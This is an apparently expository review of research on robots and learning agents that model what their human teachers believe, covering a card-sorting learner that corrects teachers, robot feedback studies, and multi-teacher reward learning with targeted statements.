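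The green cards make this rule hard to teach. There are 24 possible rules, six for each of four properties. If the teacher puts only red cards in bin 1 and only blue cards in bin 2, three colour rules remain however many cards they place: the true one, one in which green belongs in bin 1 and red can go in either bin, and one in which green belongs in bin 2 and blue can go in either. The teacher has to put a green card in each bin to rule out the other two. If the learner treated every placement as certain evidence, four well-chosen cards would be enough, reducing the 24 rules to 16, then 9, 5 and finally 1.

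People may not think of the green cards, because a green card doesn't look like an example of a rule about red and blue. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Callaghan and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one believes or expects. A teacher with this bias who expects the learner to talk about red and blue may not take in a remark about diamonds.

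### How the learner detects a mistaken belief

The learner keeps several models of its teacher, some of which include the representativeness heuristic or confirmation bias. The representativeness heuristic distorts what the teacher thinks the learner infers from a card, while confirmation bias distorts what the teacher infers from the learner's remarks. In a biased model, evidence counts for more when it resembles the rule, and a parameter sets how much more. Whenever the teacher places a card, the learner raises the probability of the models that predicted that placement.

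Each model of the teacher also implies what the teacher thinks the learner believes, which the learner compares with its actual belief. In a simplified, invented example, the learner thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the rule is about colour. It is 80% sure that its teacher is biased, and a biased teacher would think the learner's probability was 0.9. An unbiased teacher would correctly put it at 0.5, so the expected gap is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.32. The learner corrects the teacher if this gap is above a threshold that the researchers set by trial and error.

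When the learner detects that the teacher is mistaken about what it knows, it makes an understanding statement, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", and then a confidence statement, such as a warning that the rule could still be about fill. When it detects no mistake, it makes only a confidence statement. Confidence statements begin with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how strong the learner's belief is, and address the question it would gain most from resolving.

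By the end of a simulated session, the learner gave the correct model of its teacher a probability of 0.99 when the teacher was biased and 0.9 when the teacher was unbiased. But early in the session with the unbiased teacher, it misread what the teacher was trying to convey and made an understanding statement suggesting that squiggles belonged in bin 1, when the rule put diamonds there. A learner that corrects teachers after only a few cards will sometimes respond to a mistake the teacher hasn't made.

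### What happened when people taught it

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, after excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Everyone taught three learners, in an order that varied between participants, and could earn up to a dollar extra for ending each session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

One learner used the full second-order model. The other two could make only confidence statements, but sometimes made two at once so that they conveyed a similar amount of information. The timed baseline made two whenever the second-order model would have made an understanding statement, and the random baseline made two at random moments. The researchers scored each card by how much it could teach the learner, divided by how much the best available card could have taught.

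The most informative comparison is between the second-order learner and the timed baseline, because both made two-part remarks on the same principle and differed only in the content of those remarks. After these remarks, people placed more informative cards with the second-order learner (p < 0.0025). The test statistic implies an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations of the within-participant differences. The advantage over the random baseline was similar.

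Callaghan and colleagues also conclude that the timing of the remarks helps. After a single confidence statement, which all three learners phrased identically, people chose better cards with the second-order learner than with the random baseline (p < 0.0006). But the second-order learner needs several cards to detect a mistake, so its single statements tend to come early, when many informative cards remain, while the random baseline's are spread over the whole session. The researchers adjusted for this kind of imbalance when they compared two-part remarks, but report no adjustment here, so the benefit of good timing may be smaller than it looks.

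The wording of the statements could also explain the main result. An understanding statement gives the rule the teacher seems to have in mind and then a rival that is still possible, so the teacher knows exactly what to rule out next. Two separate confidence statements make this choice less clear. A learner without any model of its teacher could use the same wording, filling in its two most probable rules. If people taught that learner equally well, the second-order model would be unnecessary in this game.

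More informative cards did not make teaching much faster. People placed fewer cards before successfully ending a session with the second-order learner than with the timed baseline (p < 0.044), but the overall difference among the three learners was not significant (p < 0.082). The pairwise result would also lose significance if corrected for three comparisons. With the second-order learner, people also made slightly fewer premature attempts to end the session, though this was only marginally significant. The learners did not differ in how long people thought about each card, how long a session took, or how many unnecessary cards people placed after the learner knew the rule. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this to the game's simplicity, since many participants found a strategy that worked with any learner.

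People rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, but were not significantly more confident about what it knew.

| Average rating | Second-order | Timed baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of feedback | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Confidence in knowing what the learner understood | 2.90 | 2.45 | 2.66 |
| Confidence that the learner was learning | 2.45 | 2.47 | 2.15 |
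| Confidence when trying to end the session | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.02 |

Only the differences in usefulness were significant. Many participants wrote that they found the learners equally easy to teach or couldn't tell them apart. The researchers suggest that people taught the second-order learner better without realizing it.

### Confidence and accuracy

Greater confidence would not necessarily have been a good result, because a teacher who ends the session too early is overconfident, and a good correction should make them less sure. The goal is for the teacher to have an accurate picture of the learner, and the confidence ratings alone don't measure that accuracy.

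*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) measured accuracy by comparing people's ratings of a robot's understanding with its actual performance. The robot had no second-order model. Each time the teacher picked up an object to sort, it indicated which bin it expected the teacher to choose. In an online study with 87 people, this feedback helped the robot learn only when it had started with a strong bias towards one sorting rule. When the robot could not represent an object's shape, and so could never learn a rule based on it, feedback led people to give more examples, but they judged more accurately how little it had understood. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

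Another way to detect misunderstandings is to ask teachers what they are trying to teach, as Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) did in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*. A virtual robot had to learn 13 concepts for a puzzle from groups of three tokens. With each group, teachers typed their intention in up to ten words, and a language model matched it to the list of concepts. The feedback depended on the share of the robot's newly learned concepts that the teacher had intended to teach. A teacher who meant to teach "large" but showed three small tokens therefore got negative feedback, even though the robot had learned something.

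The 50 people who received this feedback taught 10.5 concepts on average. Another 50 were told only whether the robot had learned anything, and taught 9.5, while 50 who received no feedback taught 8.9. The difference between the first two groups is significant only on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. As with the card game, people did not report understanding the robot better. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, those with intention-based feedback gave the lowest average rating of the three groups, 2.06 out of 5.

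### When several people teach the same robot

Even an unbiased teacher can have the wrong picture of a robot. *Synchronizing Beliefs with Second-Order Theory-of-Mind in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) describes a household robot that learns to set a table over a week. On Monday, one family member teaches it where the plates go. Later, another corrects how it handles the cutlery, and nobody is present throughout. Each person knows only what they taught, so their picture of the robot becomes outdated while someone else is teaching.

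The robot in this work learns reward weights θ from comparisons. The teacher shows it two trajectories and says which is better, which gives the robot a half-space constraint that rules out some values of θ. The teacher picks the comparison that would remove the most from what they think the robot believes. If their picture of that belief is out of date, the comparison may only remove possibilities the robot has already ruled out.

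Mirenzi and Admoni want the teacher to choose the comparisons because the teacher knows θ*. A robot that chooses its own comparisons can eliminate at most half of its belief on average, but a teacher can choose one whose answer eliminates far more. The teacher can also aim at the right trade-off. Each comparison tests one direction in the space of weights. With 20 features, a direction chosen without knowing θ* has an average overlap with it of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this shrinks as features are added. A teacher who contrasts θ* with weights the robot might wrongly believe gets an overlap of about 0.71 for any large number of features. Using an approximation for the robot's belief, Mirenzi and Admoni prove that the teacher's advantage in the early rounds grows with the square root of the number of features. The proof assumes that the teacher's picture of what the robot knows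 is up to date.

To keep the teacher's picture of what it knows up to date, the robot makes understanding statements. Each one is a comparison in the same form the teacher uses, giving a pair of trajectories and which of the two the robot now prefers. The teacher applies the resulting constraint to their picture of the robot. Mirenzi and Admoni compare two ways of choosing which statement to make.

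To make an average statement, the robot averages all the weights it considers possible, according to their probabilities, and states the constraint that points in the direction of that average. It doesn't need a model of the teacher to do this.

To make a targeted statement, the robot considers the constraints that fit its beliefs and looks for the one that would remove the most error from the teacher's picture of those beliefs. This takes a second-order model, because the robot has to work out what the teacher thinks it believes and how each possible statement would change that.

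If the teacher is behind by about the same amount in every direction, both methods choose nearly the same statement. They differ when most of the error is in one direction, for example because the teacher missed all the lessons about cutlery.

### Counting a teacher's error in bits

Mirenzi and Admoni score a constraint by the share of belief it removes. Converting that share to bits makes it easier to compare with how far behind a teacher is:

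bits removed = −log₂(share of the belief that remains).

Removing half of the belief gives 1 bit of information, and removing three quarters gives 2 bits. Bits also measure how far behind a teacher is. If the robot has learned 2 bits from other people since a teacher's last turn, the teacher's picture of what the robot knows is four times too broad. The robot can correct that picture by making statements to the teacher.

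An invented example with two features shows how much the choice of statement can matter. The robot's possible weights, scaled to length 1, form a circle. Suppose the teacher thinks the robot considers every direction from 0° to 180° possible, but the robot has already narrowed them to those from 0° to 45°. The teacher's range is four times too wide, a gap of 2 bits. A targeted statement puts the boundary at 45° and closes the whole gap. An average statement keeps everything within 90° of the centre of the robot's belief, which is 22.5°. This leaves the teacher with 0° to 112.5°, five eighths of the original range, so it removes only −log₂(5/8) ≈ 0.68 bits.

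These figures hold only if the teacher updates without noise. Mirenzi and Admoni also assume noiseless answers when they show that a robot choosing its own comparisons should pick those that halve its belief.

The comparison changes when the teacher is noisy. Suppose that, in the circle example, each statement only makes the teacher cut the probability of the contradicted directions to a fifth. The table shows the probability the teacher then gives to the robot's actual 45° range, starting from 25%.

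| Teacher | After the average statement | After the targeted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 40% | 100% |
| Noisy | 36% | 63% |

The targeted statement is still better, but it loses much more of its effect because it relies on the teacher giving up a large part of their picture at once, which a cautious teacher won't do. Repeating the statement would raise the noisy teacher's figure to 89%.

Even without noise, removing belief doesn't always bring the robot closer to θ*. Suppose half of its belief lies 10° to one side of θ* and half lies 90° to the other. A correct comparison with its boundary 5° from θ* could eliminate the half at 10° and leave the half at 90°. Mirenzi and Admoni's claim that removing more belief helps is therefore true on average but not for every comparison.

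### Simulated teachers who take turns

Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns teaching a robot a reward function with 20 features, two rounds at a time. Each teacher updated their picture of what the robot knew only from their own comparisons and any statements the robot made. The simulations also included ideal teachers, who always knew exactly what the robot believed, and a robot that chose its own comparisons. The table lists the conditions from best to worst by how closely the robot's belief matched θ*, averaged over 50 trials.

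| Who chooses the comparisons | Error in the teachers' picture of the robot |
|---|---|
| Ideal teachers | none |
| Teachers who receive targeted statements | falls steadily |
| Teachers who receive average statements | stays within bounds |
| Teachers who receive no statements | jumps when a new teacher takes over |
| The robot | not applicable |

Even teachers with an outdated picture of what the robot knew did better than a robot choosing for itself. Increasing the number of targeted statements per turn brought the results closer to those of ideal teachers, and a few statements recovered most of the loss caused by outdated pictures. But the set-up favoured targeted statements over average ones, because teachers who take turns miss particular lessons and so make errors in one direction, which targeted statements are designed to correct.

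The gap between ideal teachers and a robot choosing for itself was wider with 40 features than with 20, which is consistent with the proof, but two cases are too few to show that the gap grows with the square root of the number of features. The proof also covers only the early rounds. Later, the centre of the robot's belief points roughly towards θ*, so the robot can choose better comparisons. More features also make it much harder for teachers to find, by random sampling, a comparison that removes nearly as much belief as possible.

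Comparing the conditions round by round leaves out the effort of reading the statements. If a new teacher takes over every two rounds and the robot makes one statement at each handover, teachers interpret one statement for every two comparisons they make. This is worthwhile only if reading a statement takes much less effort than coming up with a good comparison. Mirenzi and Admoni acknowledge that statements add interruptions and workload, and they leave the number per turn for the designer to set.

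*Synchronizing Beliefs* reports no results from people, but it describes a study, then still under development, in which participants would teach a robot to arrange objects on a table. In one condition, the robot would choose its own comparisons. In the other three, the participant would choose them and receive no statements, average statements or targeted statements.

The comparison between average and targeted statements is the most relevant to second-order theory of mind. If people taught equally well with both, a robot could report what it had learned without modelling what its teacher thinks.

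### Do real teachers update as the robot assumes?

Targeted statements may work less well with people than in these simulations, because the robot's model of a real teacher will be less accurate. A simulated teacher starts with a known picture of the robot, applies every constraint as the theory prescribes, and calculates which comparison to make next, so the robot can work out the teacher's error and choose a statement that fixes it. With a person, the robot has to guess the error, and a statement based on a wrong guess may be less useful than a plain report of the average. The simulations also let teachers and robots use any direction in weight space as a comparison, whereas a real robot has to find two trajectories it can perform that differ in that direction.

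People must also understand what the robot's feedback refers to. In a follow-up to their online study, Huang and colleagues had a real robot look towards the bin it expected the teacher to choose, without explaining this to the 17 participants. Nine realised that the gaze showed what the robot believed. The others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding to acknowledge the example, and the feedback did not improve their teaching. A sentence like those in the card game is harder to misunderstand than a pair of trajectories, which a teacher has to interpret before revising their picture of the robot.

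Teachers may also not know which possibilities the learner is considering. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) told 20 people that a machine lights up when two particular blocks are on top of it, and asked them to choose examples that would teach this to someone else. The teachers' confidence that a learner would succeed averaged 6.05 out of 7, but only 52% of the 200 learners who saw the examples could explain the rule. Some thought that the distance between the blocks mattered, or that the letters on them had to spell a word.

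The examples were good for a learner who considered only simple combinations of blocks. A model that considered only those combinations worked out the rule from 15 of the 20 teachers' examples, but one that also considered slightly more complex combinations did so from only five. Aboody and colleagues showed a new group of learners two similar machines before giving them the same examples, so that the learners knew what kind of rule to expect, and 75% could explain the rule.

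The teachers were wrong about which ideas the learners had in mind and about how many the learners had already ruled out. Neither kind of understanding statement is designed to correct the first mistake. In the card game, the teacher and learner both know what form a rule can take, and Mirenzi and Admoni's teachers know every feature the robot considers. If a person doesn't realise that a table-setting robot also pays attention to the colour of the plates, a statement about where the plates go won't tell them.

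People may not keep a detailed picture of the learner. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues had people guide a learner with limited knowledge through a network of rewards, and found that the teachers used both simple rules of thumb and reasoning about what the learner knew. Correcting a teacher's picture of the robot can change their teaching only as far as they rely on that picture. A teacher who always starts with the plates will do so whatever the robot tells them about its progress.

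A robot could check its assumptions by occasionally asking a teacher to predict what it would do, as the grid-world robots do when they test their pupils. Each prediction would show what the teacher thinks the robot has learned, and the robot could compare this with its own estimate of what the teacher thinks. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (2024) shows the value of such evidence in a simulation of the reverse case, where a person works out from a system's questions that it has the wrong idea of their preferences. The person then teaches it with an example that contrasts the wrong idea with the right one. A simulated person who doesn't draw this inference picks an example in which both options are close to their true preference, which does less to correct the mistake.
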